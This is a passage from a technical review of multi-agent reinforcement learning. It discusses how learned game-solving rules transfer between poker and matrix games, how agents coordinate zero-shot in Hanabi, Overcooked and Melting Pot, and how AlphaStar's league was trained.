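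The harder test was transfer from Kuhn poker to Leduc poker. The researchers count 2¹² = 4,096 pure strategies in Kuhn and 3^936, or about 10^446, in Leduc. The frozen network produced less exploitable Leduc strategies than the PSRO variants did. Only the learned rule transferred, since the Leduc policies were new.

Results in Kuhn poker did not reliably predict results in Leduc. With exact best replies, NAC did slightly worse than PSRO in Kuhn, where both came very close to zero exploitability, but better in Leduc. With approximate replies that played the best action a fixed 75% of the time, NAC did well in Kuhn but did not carry over to Leduc. It did carry over when the size of the error varied at random. Feng and colleagues believe this variety exposed the network to more of the game's dynamics. Training with noise seems to have helped the prisoner's dilemma strategies in Glynatsi and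 colleagues' tournaments in a similar way.

They limit their claim to larger games with "a similar underlying structure", and suggest that Kuhn and Leduc are similar because both are forms of poker. But they offer no way to measure similarity, so a researcher cannot check whether a new game qualifies before trying it.

It is also unclear what the network learned. Reordering the policies shouldn't change how much weight each one gets, but several designs that worked well lack this property. Feng and colleagues suspect that good mixtures follow regular patterns as the population grows, so a network can do well without being able to solve payoff tables in general. Such a pattern could easily carry over between two poker games and fail in a game where populations develop differently.

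### Regret minimisers tuned to one kind of game

Another approach is to learn how each player should adjust its strategy. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the basis of many poker programs, keeps a running total of regret for each action at every decision point and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals are 3, 1 and −2, it plays the actions with probabilities 75%, 25% and 0%.

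Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization*, trained neural networks to speed this up. They compared two designs:

- NOA takes the regrets as input and outputs the action probabilities directly.
- NPCFR predicts the next regret, adds the prediction to the running totals and then applies the usual rule. It is guaranteed to converge for any bounded predictions, so a bad network can slow it down but cannot stop it.

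The paper reports results for both a 3 by 3 matrix game and Texas hold'em, but the researchers trained separate networks for each, so nothing carried over from one to the other. The matrix game was a version of rock-paper-scissors with two of its nine payoffs varying at random. The poker games covered the last round of betting, with random public cards and 24,696 decision points. The table shows how many iterations each method needed to reach a given exploitability in poker.

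| Target exploitability | Best of six hand-designed methods | NOA | NPCFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 35 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 54 | more than 512 | 44 |

NOA was fastest at first but never reached the last target. Its networks were trained on runs of 32 iterations, and nothing in its design forces it to keep improving beyond that. Sychrovský and colleagues suggest that its strategy can stay poor at some decision points, leaving the whole strategy exploitable. NPCFR kept improving because regrets at neglected decision points build up until the usual rule responds to them.

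The researchers froze the networks trained on modified rock-paper-scissors and tested them on 3 by 3 games in which all nine payoffs were random. Every learned method got much worse. NOA seemed not to converge, and NPCFR converged more slowly than the ordinary methods it was meant to improve on. Unfamiliar payoffs were therefore enough to remove the benefit, even though the games were no larger. NPCFR kept its guarantee, which came from the human-designed part of the algorithm. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) applies similar training to general-sum games and also finds that the learned algorithms can lose their advantage outside the games they were trained on.

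These results are consistent with those of Feng and colleagues, but they suggest that similarity between the games matters more than their size. The training games in the matrix experiment differed in only two payoffs, so training put little pressure on the networks to learn anything more general.

### Algorithms written by a language model

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, searched for better rules written as readable code. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) repeatedly rewrites a program. They ran each new version on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, a bidding game called Goofspiel with four cards, and liar's dice with five-sided dice. Versions with lower exploitability were more likely to be chosen for further rewriting.

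The researchers then tested the best program unchanged on 14 other games. These included larger versions of the training games, such as three-player Leduc and liar's dice with six-sided dice, as well as versions of Blotto and Battleship. The evolved form of CFR, called VAD-CFR, ranked in the top three on all 18 games against seven hand-designed methods. It came first on 15, so it must have come first on at least 11 of the 14 test games. This is the broadest successful transfer of an unchanged rule among these studies.

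Li and colleagues also removed parts of the program to find out which ones carried over. The table shows the typical factor by which exploitability changed, calculated from their published scores. A factor of 10 means the program became ten times as exploitable without that part.

| Part removed | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking how much regrets fluctuate | × 7 | × 1.07 |
| Boosting some of the latest regrets | × 9 | × 1.6 |
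| Predicting the next regret | × 11 million | × 8 |
| Discounting positive and negative regrets differently | × 16,000 | × 12 |
| Waiting 500 iterations before averaging | × 180,000 | × 101 |

(The scores average the middle half of the games, which means only two of the four training games.)

Every part of the program mattered more in the training games than in the test games. Tracking fluctuations cut the program's exploitability by a factor of seven in training but barely helped in the test games. The program had therefore overfitted to the four training games, even though it was readable code rather than a large neural network.

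The researchers also wrote a simpler version that kept only the last three parts in the table. It was typically 24% less exploitable than the full program in the test games but about six times more exploitable in the training games. They had already seen how each part performed in the test games, so those games were not a fully independent test of the simpler version.

The 500-iteration delay may also not suit runs of other lengths. CFR outputs an average over its iterations, and leaving out the early ones removes a lot of poor play. But every run in these comparisons lasted 1,000 iterations, so the delay was exactly half the run. In a game so large that a researcher could run only 400 iterations, the program would stop before it started averaging.

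Li and colleagues also evolved a version of PSRO. It too ranked in the top three on all 18 games, and a simplified version was again somewhat less exploitable in the test games. They used exact best replies and exact payoffs, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the approximation error that large games always have. The results for Neural Auto-Curricula suggest that the best way to choose opponents depends on how good the replies are.

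The researchers acknowledge that all of these results come from a single evolutionary run and that most of the test games belong to the same three families as the training games.

### Language models on larger matrices

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model trained on small zero-sum games could solve larger ones. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a payoff matrix and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. An answer passed if the average amount a player could gain by switching strategies was less than 10% of the payoff range.

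Before training, the model scored perfectly on famous games identified by name but passed only 34% of anonymous 2 by 2 games and 2% of 5 by 5 games. This gap suggests that the model was mostly recalling textbook answers. Singh and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament lacked this kind of disguised test.

The researchers then trained the model only on 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 games with random integer payoffs from −9 to 9. In one method, the model learned to imitate solutions from an exact solver. In the other, called VERGE, it was rewarded for low exploitability and was not given any solutions. The table shows the percentage of games passed. The trained models' results are averages over three training runs.

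| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, best of four answers | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Imitation, best of four answers | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Imitation, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| VERGE, best of four answers | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
| VERGE, first answer | 77 | 50 | 21 | 7 |
| Pure action with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |

The main result is a rise from 2% to 61% on 5 by 5 games, a size the model had never trained on. But this result counts the best of the model's four answers, as judged by exact exploitability. On first answers, imitation passes 33% of 5 by 5 games and 12% of 7 by 7 games. The simple heuristic in the last row, which picks the single action with the best worst case, passes 28% and 10%. Each test used 50 games, so these differences are too small to show that the model beats the heuristic on larger games.

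In a second experiment, Nie and colleagues placed 3 by 3 games inside 12 by 12 matrices by adding actions that a sensible player would never use. The imitation model passed 95% of these games, compared with about 1% of ordinary random 12 by 12 games. When the researchers surrounded the same 3 by 3 block with random payoffs instead, the model passed only 6%. The model could therefore handle a larger matrix as long as the extra actions didn't matter.

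This matches the difference between adding a second rock to rock-paper-scissors and adding the well. But the useless actions here were unusually easy to spot, because their payoffs were worse than any in the original game. In a gridworld, a player usually has to explore to find out which actions are useless.

In theory, VERGE might transfer better than imitation. If no payoff changes by more than δ, the exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies changes by at most 2δ, but the solver's answer can jump. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0.001 and −0.001, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each side half the time. If the payoffs become zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and the solver may return "always heads". A model that imitates the solver has to learn these jumps.

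In one training run, VERGE transferred better than imitation to 8 by 8 games with normally distributed payoffs, passing 83% of them while imitation passed 50%. But over three training runs and 100 games, VERGE averaged 36% with a standard deviation of 29 points, and imitation averaged 49% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The theorem applies to fixed strategies, so it does not guarantee that a trained model will do well on new payoffs.

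### Why larger random games can be easier

The same experiment included games as large as 20 by 20, and the results revealed a pitfall in this kind of test. The figures below are percentages of games passed, from one training run and 30 games per cell. "Uniform" means playing every action with equal probability, whatever the payoffs.

| Payoffs | Player | 8×8 | 12×12 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
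| Gaussian | Uniform | 33 | 63 | 100 |
| Gaussian | Imitation | 50 | 40 | 37 |
| Gaussian | VERGE | 83 | 33 | 0 |
| Integer | Uniform | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Integer | Imitation | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Integer | VERGE | 23 | 3 | 0 |

Uniform play, which gives every action the same probability, passes every time on 20 by 20 Gaussian games. If a model had learned only to play this way, its score would have risen from 33% to 100% as the games grew, which would look like excellent transfer.

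A short calculation explains this. Suppose every payoff in an *n* by *n* matrix is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Against an opponent who plays uniformly, the expected payoff of each row is the average of *n* random numbers, so it has a standard deviation of only σ/√*n*. The best of *n* such rows is about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean. The most a player can gain by switching from uniform play is therefore roughly

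σ√(2 ln *n* / *n*)

per round. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, because good and bad payoffs average out within every row. The formula gives 0.72σ for *n* = 8 and 0.55σ for *n* = 20. It is somewhat too high for small matrices, and the table below uses more exact values for Gaussian averages.

The pass mark makes the effect stronger for Gaussian payoffs because it depends on the gain divided by the range of payoffs. A larger Gaussian matrix contains more extreme values, which widen the range. With integer payoffs from −9 to 9, the range can't exceed 18.

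| | Gaussian, 8×8 | Gaussian, 20×20 | Integer, 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gain from switching | 0.50σ | 0.42σ | 0.42σ |
| Typical range of payoffs | 4.7σ | 5.9σ | 3.3σ |
| Gain divided by range | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Uniform play passes | 33% | 100% | 10% |

With a pass mark of 0.10, these ratios explain the success of uniform play well. They also suggest that uniform play would start to pass most integer games at a size of around 50 by 50.

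Low exploitability in a large random game is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the player also beats uniform play. Comparing methods on the same matrices, as Feng and colleagues did, is safer than using a fixed pass mark. VERGE's score of 0 on the largest Gaussian games may understate its skill, because the model failed to produce a readable list of 20 probabilities in any of them.

Games in space and time don't generally become easier in this way, because their payoffs are not independent random numbers. An agent that moves at random in laser tag will rarely tag anyone, even on a larger map.

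### The remaining distance to games in space and time

Most of these tests use zero-sum games, where robustness means being hard to exploit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested whether a language model's cooperative behaviour carries over between general-sum games. They fine-tuned the model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with moral rewards, such as a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, or the two players' combined payoff. They report that some of the resulting strategies generalised to several other matrix games. Piche and colleagues did not test this kind of policy transfer because they trained new agents for each game. But the new games in Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's study were also small payoff tables, so they tested transfer to different payoffs, not to larger games.

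Even the largest games in these studies are much smaller than a gridworld. Li and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly, which limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 information states (situations that a player can tell apart). A gridworld player with five actions and only two possible observations per step can have a million different histories after six steps, and the gridworld episodes in earlier sections often last hundreds of steps.

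Two tests came somewhat closer to large games in space and time. Feng and colleagues' frozen network performed well on a payoff table of agents from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. StarCraft has movement, long horizons and hidden information, but the network only had to work with a finished table of results, and no new agent learned to play the game. Li and colleagues' test games included Battleship, where players search a grid for hidden ships, and VAD-CFR ranked in the top three on it as well. But the ships don't move, and the versions tested were small enough to analyse exactly.

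Single-agent work gives some reason for optimism. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh and colleagues learned an update rule in toy environments and then used it with some success to train agents on Atari games. But these agents didn't face opponents who were also learning, so the experiment doesn't test robustness to other players.

Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which is to freeze a rule learned in matrix games and use it to train agents in a larger game such as Running With Scissors. Lee and colleagues came close with their learned update rule for opponent shaping, but they trained a separate version for the Coin Game. Feng and colleagues name StarCraft as a possible next step for their method, which would then need reinforcement learning to find the best replies and hundreds of simulated games to estimate each entry in the payoff table.

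## Tests with unfamiliar partners

Another way to test robustness is to keep the game the same and change the other players. Researchers train an agent with one set of partners, freeze it, and pair it with partners it did not train with. They have done this in a ten-row payoff table, a card game, a simulated shared kitchen and dozens of gridworlds, several of which are built around a matrix game.

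### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a small coordination game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, each scores 1 for any of the first nine or 0.9 for the tenth; otherwise they score nothing. The first nine levers look identical, so two players who both pick from them match only one time in nine and score 1/9 on average. If both choose the tenth lever, each scores 0.9.

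Self-play agents earn 1 with their training partners but usually fail in cross-play, like the agents in the earlier colour-matching example. Hu and colleagues point out that the odd lever is the only choice that training for the highest team score would never produce.

Self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected return, *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play, the alternative that Hu and colleagues propose, maximises

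average over φ of *J*(π¹, φ(π²))

where φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, φ reshuffles the nine identical levers. If both players choose the odd lever with probability *q*, the average is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9. This is 1/9 when *q* = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *q* = 1, so other-play selects the odd lever.

Other-play needs only a small change to ordinary training. In each episode, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling, so it can't rely on a convention that depends on the labels. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers both use other-play, neither can gain by switching to another training method, and no other stable pair of methods gives a higher reward. The proof assumes that the designers know the game's symmetries and share no other clues. Other-play doesn't help when the options differ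 only in their labels. With ten identical levers, it scores 0.1, the same as guessing.

### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues then tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. They try to play the cards of each colour in rank order, for a maximum of 25 points, and the game ends early if they make three mistakes. Swapping the colours does not change the game, so the researchers used colour swaps as the relabellings.

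The researchers added other-play to SAD, which was then the best learning method for Hanabi. In some versions, the agents also had the extra task of predicting whether each card was playable or safe to discard. The researchers trained 12 agents per version, using four network designs.

| Training | With training partner | With the other 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
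| SAD and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four versions score about 24 with their training partners, so self-play scores don't show the differences in the last column. The prediction task alone improved cross-play more than other-play alone did, even though the task doesn't involve symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards.

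Other-play removes only the conventions that relabelling disturbs. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention works equally well after the colours are swapped, but an unfamiliar partner could not guess it. Agents with larger networks also coordinated less well with each other, because their strategies differed in more ways. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), other-play agents tend to hint a card's rank to tell the partner to play it. A convention based on colour could work too, so two agents with sensible conventions might still misunderstand each other.

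Hu and colleagues tested other-play with 20 members of a board game club. Each person played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent, and both agents played the same set of decks. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

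The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, about a point below the average for the full other-play method. With people, the gap was 6.6 points. Cross-play between training runs therefore ranked the two methods correctly but greatly overestimated how well the self-play agent would do with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether agents still coordinate when their implementation details differ as well as their random seeds.

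*Off-Belief Learning* (2021), by several of the same researchers, goes further in removing conventions. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so the agent takes a hint to mean only what it literally reveals. In Hanabi, these agents score almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with their training partners.

### Overcooked

Hanabi has hidden information and a long horizon, but its players don't move through space. In Overcooked, two cooks share a gridworld kitchen and a common reward. In the version described in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), they have to collect tomatoes, put them in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup without getting in each other's way.

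That study first trains a collection of self-play agents, keeping earlier and less skilled versions of each, and then trains a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent did better with people than an ordinary self-play agent did, although its training used no human data.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) varies the kitchen rather than the training partners. A single policy trains in self-play on randomly generated layouts, with about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possible. In cross-play, this policy outperformed agents trained with a population of partners, and it also achieved higher cooperation scores than they did in tests with people. The policy's claimed advantage over the best existing methods is only in participants' ratings, which do not necessarily reflect how much soup a team delivers.

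In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why training in new kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners. They added situations that might arise with an unknown partner to the training of ordinary agents, and found that most failures with unfamiliar partners came from a lack of such experience. For example, an agent that has always worked with one tidy partner may never have seen an onion left on the wrong counter, and may not know what to do next. Varied layouts would expose it to many more situations, whoever its partner is.

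Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. Their replacement adds hidden information and randomness. Experiencing every situation in the new game is not enough to coordinate well with a stranger, and some tasks require partners to work out how to communicate as they play.

The lever game, by contrast, has only one situation, so agents fail because their conventions clash, never because they lack experience. A method that solves it may therefore not help agents handle unfamiliar situations, which is the main problem in the original Overcooked. Likewise, training on more layouts would not help partners choose the same lever.

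### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot covers many more kinds of game, including ones where players' interests conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides each test, called a scenario, into two parts. The substrate is the physical world, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of ready-made agents that live in it.

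Researchers may train their own agents, called focal agents, in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population. The main score is the focal agents' average return in the scenario. In resident scenarios, focal agents outnumber the background agents, so the test is whether their way of playing still works when a few visitors join. In visitor scenarios, focal agents are the minority and have to adapt to the others.

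Leibo and colleagues gave the background agents distinct habits. They trained many of these agents with special rewards, such as a reward for collecting one kind of token, and combined some of the learned behaviours with simple code. In the prisoner's dilemma, some agents always cooperate, some always defect, and "grim reciprocators" cooperate until someone has defected on them once or twice.

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. The second, by Agapiou and colleagues, has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. In both, the focal agents have already trained on the map and the rules, so only the other players are new. Melting Pot therefore tests robustness within a large game, and a good score is not evidence that a strategy has carried over from a small one.

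### Selfish and prosocial agents

Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms to train both selfish agents, which maximised their own reward, and prosocial agents, which maximised the group's average reward. The table gives results for eight-player versions of three "in the matrix" games. The scores are averages over the three algorithms, calculated from the published returns. The last column is for an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario to show roughly what score was possible.

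| Game and partners | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: training partners | 7.2 | 20.5 | – |
| visiting seven cooperators | 26.8 | 5.7 | 55.7 |
| visited by two defectors | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| visiting reciprocators that forgive once | 44.1 | 8.8 | 60.8 |
| Stag hunt: training partners | 28.7 | 31.0 | – |
| visiting seven stag hunters | 32.7 | 18.5 | 65.9 |
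| visiting seven hare hunters | 25.3 | 4.2 | 54.4 |
| Pure coordination: training partners | 4.3 | 3.7 | – |
| visiting fans of one colour | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, prosocial agents earn nearly three times as much as selfish ones when they play among themselves, but usually less when they play with strangers. Leibo and colleagues found the same pattern across most of Melting Pot. They explain that prosocial agents never meet a defector in training, so they learn only to cooperate, and defectors can exploit them in the tests.

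This explanation fits the stag hunt, where a prosocial agent among hare hunters earns almost nothing. It fits the prisoner's dilemma less well, because prosocial agents earn only slightly less than selfish ones when two defectors visit. The big differences are in the scenarios with cooperators and reciprocators, where a selfish agent can take advantage of its hosts.

The finding is therefore partly due to how robustness was measured. An agent that defects against seven trusting strangers counts as robust because it gets a high score. When Leibo and colleagues measured the background population's returns instead, the strangers generally did better with prosocial visitors. The river-cleaning game Clean Up was also an important exception to the main finding, because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better there than random play.

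Pure coordination resembles the lever game. Players earn a reward when they meet someone who has collected the same colour, and no colour is better than another. Unlike in the lever game, they can watch what others collect and copy it. The trained agents made little use of this. Selfish ones lost about two-thirds of their score when they visited a group with a fixed favourite colour. The exploiters did much better, but each had learned in training which colour to collect.

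Filling every place in a game with copies of one trained agent can also reveal hidden specialisation. Leibo and colleagues ran this test in a chemistry game where players keep two cycles of reactions running. Agents trained with the algorithm OPRE scored 237.9 with their training partners but 1.5 with copies of themselves. They had evidently divided the work, so copies of a single specialist left most of it undone.

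### Ranked policy memory

One remedy is to train agents with more varied partners. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) does this with a ranked policy memory, which saves earlier versions of the agents and sorts them by score. At the start of some episodes, the method picks ranks at random and then a saved policy from each rank, so that skilled agents and beginners play together. Without the ranks, weak policies from early training would fill most of the places because there are so many of them.

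They tested it on one scenario in each of six Melting Pot substrates, five of which contain a matrix game. They report that it scored about 402% higher on average than MAPPO, the algorithm they built it on.

That percentage can mislead because the baselines scored poorly in most of these scenarios, and a small gain on a very low score is a large percentage. In the stag hunt test, where one agent visits seven stag hunters, ranked policy memory reached about 14. Leibo and colleagues' selfish agents had scored between 30 and 34 in what appears to be the same scenario. The comparison shows how low the baseline scores were, but not that ranked policy memory is a worse method, because the selfish agents had trained for much longer.

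The rank width also needs careful tuning. In pure coordination, the method scored 0.76 with the best width, between 0.36 and 0.42 with three others, and 0.22 when it picked saved policies without ranks. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best width scored 10.56 and picking without ranks scored 9.78, while the widest ranks scored only 4.24. Qiu and colleagues say that finding the right width takes several attempts. They compared the widths in the test scenarios, and if they also used those scores to choose the width, the partners were no longer entirely unfamiliar. They trained their method three times, so small differences are unreliable.

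### The 2023 contest

A contest can reduce this kind of tuning by keeping the tests secret. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes one with more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The contest used four substrates: the prisoner's dilemma in the matrix, Clean Up, a berry-planting game and a game about territory. A score above 1 meant a team had beaten the best baseline from Agapiou and colleagues.

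| Stage | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held out | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 held out, including those 12 | 23 | 8 |

The number of successful teams did not fall on the held-out scenarios, but Trivedi and colleagues don't report how far each team's score fell or whether the same eight teams succeeded each time. The held-out scenarios were also not very different from the public ones. They came from the same categories, and teams had ten days to adjust their agents using scores from 12 of the held-out scenarios. The organisers suspect that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended.

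The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of using learning, with a search algorithm to find the shortest path to a goal. Its agents also used tricks to recognise one another. In the territory game, each began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated a neighbour as a stranger if it didn't do the same. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners. The Southampton programs had won the 2004 prisoner's dilemma competition in much the same way.

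Teams that used reinforcement learning also beat the baselines, often with rewards designed for each substrate. Trivedi and colleagues think learned agents would have had a better chance against hand-written ones if the games' rules had been harder to understand.

The top-ranked teams often scored highly in ways that left the strangers worse off, and the strangers tended to do especially badly with the hand-written agents. In one territory scenario, two focal agents worked together to eliminate the only stranger and then shared the land. The organisers had wanted to reward cooperation, and concluded that they should also have measured the strangers' welfare.

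Teams' performance also varied widely between games, which the overall ranking does not show. Of the eight teams that Trivedi and colleagues analysed in detail, the overall winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma. It followed simple rules in that game, collecting red tokens if any were visible and green ones otherwise, then seeking out a partner once it had two of either colour. Another team described red as the token for defecting, so the winner mostly defected in this game.

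The other team, monkey_king, came closer to carrying a matrix-game strategy into a gridworld. Its agent collected tokens, looked for partners and tried to cooperate, but switched to defecting after five defections against it. This is essentially the grim strategy from repeated games with a higher threshold for defecting. The team also had to write code that a matrix game doesn't require, to read the colours on the screen, find paths around obstacles and choose another token when a rival was heading for the same one.

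### Language-model agents

A language model is trained on many descriptions of how people cooperate, so it may share conventions with unfamiliar partners. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) uses one to play Melting Pot games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Running With Scissors. The model generates guesses about the other players' strategies, uses them to predict their next actions, and keeps the guesses that predict well. Separate code turns its plans into movements. The paper reports better results than earlier language-model agents and reinforcement learning baselines in several kinds of game.

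More recent tests have used Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) had teams of two to five models track what each hint implied over many turns. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-minis, the score was between those two averages. The paper contrasts this with reinforcement learning agents, whose scores drop sharply when they change partners.

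The evidence is preliminary and comes from a single pair of models. These teams scored far below the 24 points that specialised agents reach with their training partners. The specialised agents get many of their points from private conventions that don't work with an unfamiliar partner, so they have more points to lose in such a pairing than models that never developed these conventions.

Two models can each reason sensibly and still disagree about what a hint means if they follow different conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game of simplified Hanabi in which GPT 5.2 held two cards of rank 1, a playable one and a useless duplicate that Gemini 3 Pro had already hinted at. Gemini repeated the hint "1", which covered both cards, as a signal to play the newly hinted one. GPT 5.2 followed a common human convention that players only give hints about cards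 worth playing, so it treated both cards as safe and played the duplicate, losing the team's only life.

### Does success in the matrix game predict success in the larger one?

None of these studies directly measured whether success with unfamiliar partners carries over from matrix games to large games. To measure it, researchers would have to test several methods with unfamiliar partners in a payoff table, then in a gridworld built around that table, and compare the rankings. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five Melting Pot substrates and tests them on a sixth. Most of these substrates are built around matrix games, but the study tests transfer between large games.

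Hu and colleagues provide the closest thing to a prediction from a small game to a large one. Before they developed other-play, they tried several other methods in Hanabi, including k-level reasoning, in which a level 1 agent learns the best reply to random play, a level 2 agent learns the best reply to level 1, and so on. Their level 5 agents scored 7.22 with their own partners and only 2.04 with others. They write that this was no surprise in hindsight, because all these methods would have failed in the lever game.

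K-level reasoning fails there. Against a partner who picks at random, each of the nine good levers earns 0.1 on average and the odd one earns 0.09. A level 1 agent therefore picks one of the nine arbitrarily, and the higher levels copy it, so two separate training runs agree only one time in nine.

The failure in the lever game did not carry over to Hanabi. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* reports competitive results with unfamiliar partners from a version that trains all the levels at the same time. Training the levels together would not help in the lever game, because the first choice would still be arbitrary. In Hanabi, a hint gives true information about a card even when a random player gives it, so a level 1 agent has a reason to respond in a particular way. The lever game lacks this kind of information, so it makes k-level reasoning look worse than it is.

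The payoff tables explain some of the Melting Pot results. A stag hunter among hare hunters earns almost nothing in the gridworld, as it would in the table. In the two-player version of Running With Scissors, the trained agents won at most 0.07 per episode on average against an opponent that always collects rock, while an exploiter won 0.39. Uniform random play in the table also fails to exploit an opponent that always plays rock.

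In the prisoner's dilemma, prosocial agents earned 20.5 with one another but only 5.7 when they visited seven unconditional cooperators. Two cooperators get the same payoff in the matrix game no matter who trained them, so the visitors must have met partners less often or started encounters with the wrong mix of tokens. A test in the matrix game could not have revealed either problem.

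## Large game-playing systems tested by attack

An attacker is trained to find an agent's weaknesses, which an unfamiliar partner may find only by chance. The attacker's results give only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, but large games rarely allow a more exact measure. Programs for StarCraft II, Stratego and Go make good test cases because they play at or near the level of the best humans and their training methods derive from algorithms proven to converge.

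### AlphaStar's league

Self-play can get stuck in a cycle, such as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new agent beats the one before, but none is harder to exploit. StarCraft II, where players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see, has many such cycles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, designed AlphaStar's training to address this problem.

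The standard remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each new agent learns a best reply to an equal mixture of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. But an agent that trains this way plays many of its games against opponents it already beats. AlphaStar's main agents instead pick an earlier opponent with probability proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the agent's chance of beating it and *p* sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With *p* = 2, an agent that beats three opponents 100%, 90% and 50% of the time plays them in 0%, 4% and 96% of these games.

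The full league had 12 learning agents of three types:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, spent at least 35% of their games in self-play and most of the rest against earlier players.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. Once they succeeded or ran out of time, they joined the league as fixed opponents and started again from a network that imitated human players.
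- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

Exploiters can be useful without being robust. For example, one that wins with a single reckless early attack forces the main agents to learn to stop it. By the end of training, the league had almost 900 players. Among them, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents.

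They tested the choice of opponents in a simplified version of the game, with one map and one race.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half hardest | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play gets almost the highest rating, but on average it loses more often than it wins against whichever earlier version of itself it plays worst, a weakness the rating alone doesn't show. Fictitious self-play, the method with the convergence proof, leads to much less forgetting but produces the weakest player, probably because the proof doesn't limit how long training may take.

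Adding main exploiters to the best of these methods raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The researchers also compared whole leagues, using the least exploitable mixture of players from each. On this measure, the score rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. These gains are large, but many of the opponents used for the ratings came from a full league, which may favour agents that trained in one.

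The finished AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games on the public StarCraft server and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't practise against it or share what they had learned. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. In an article by Garisto (2019), the AI researcher Dave Churchill suggested that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

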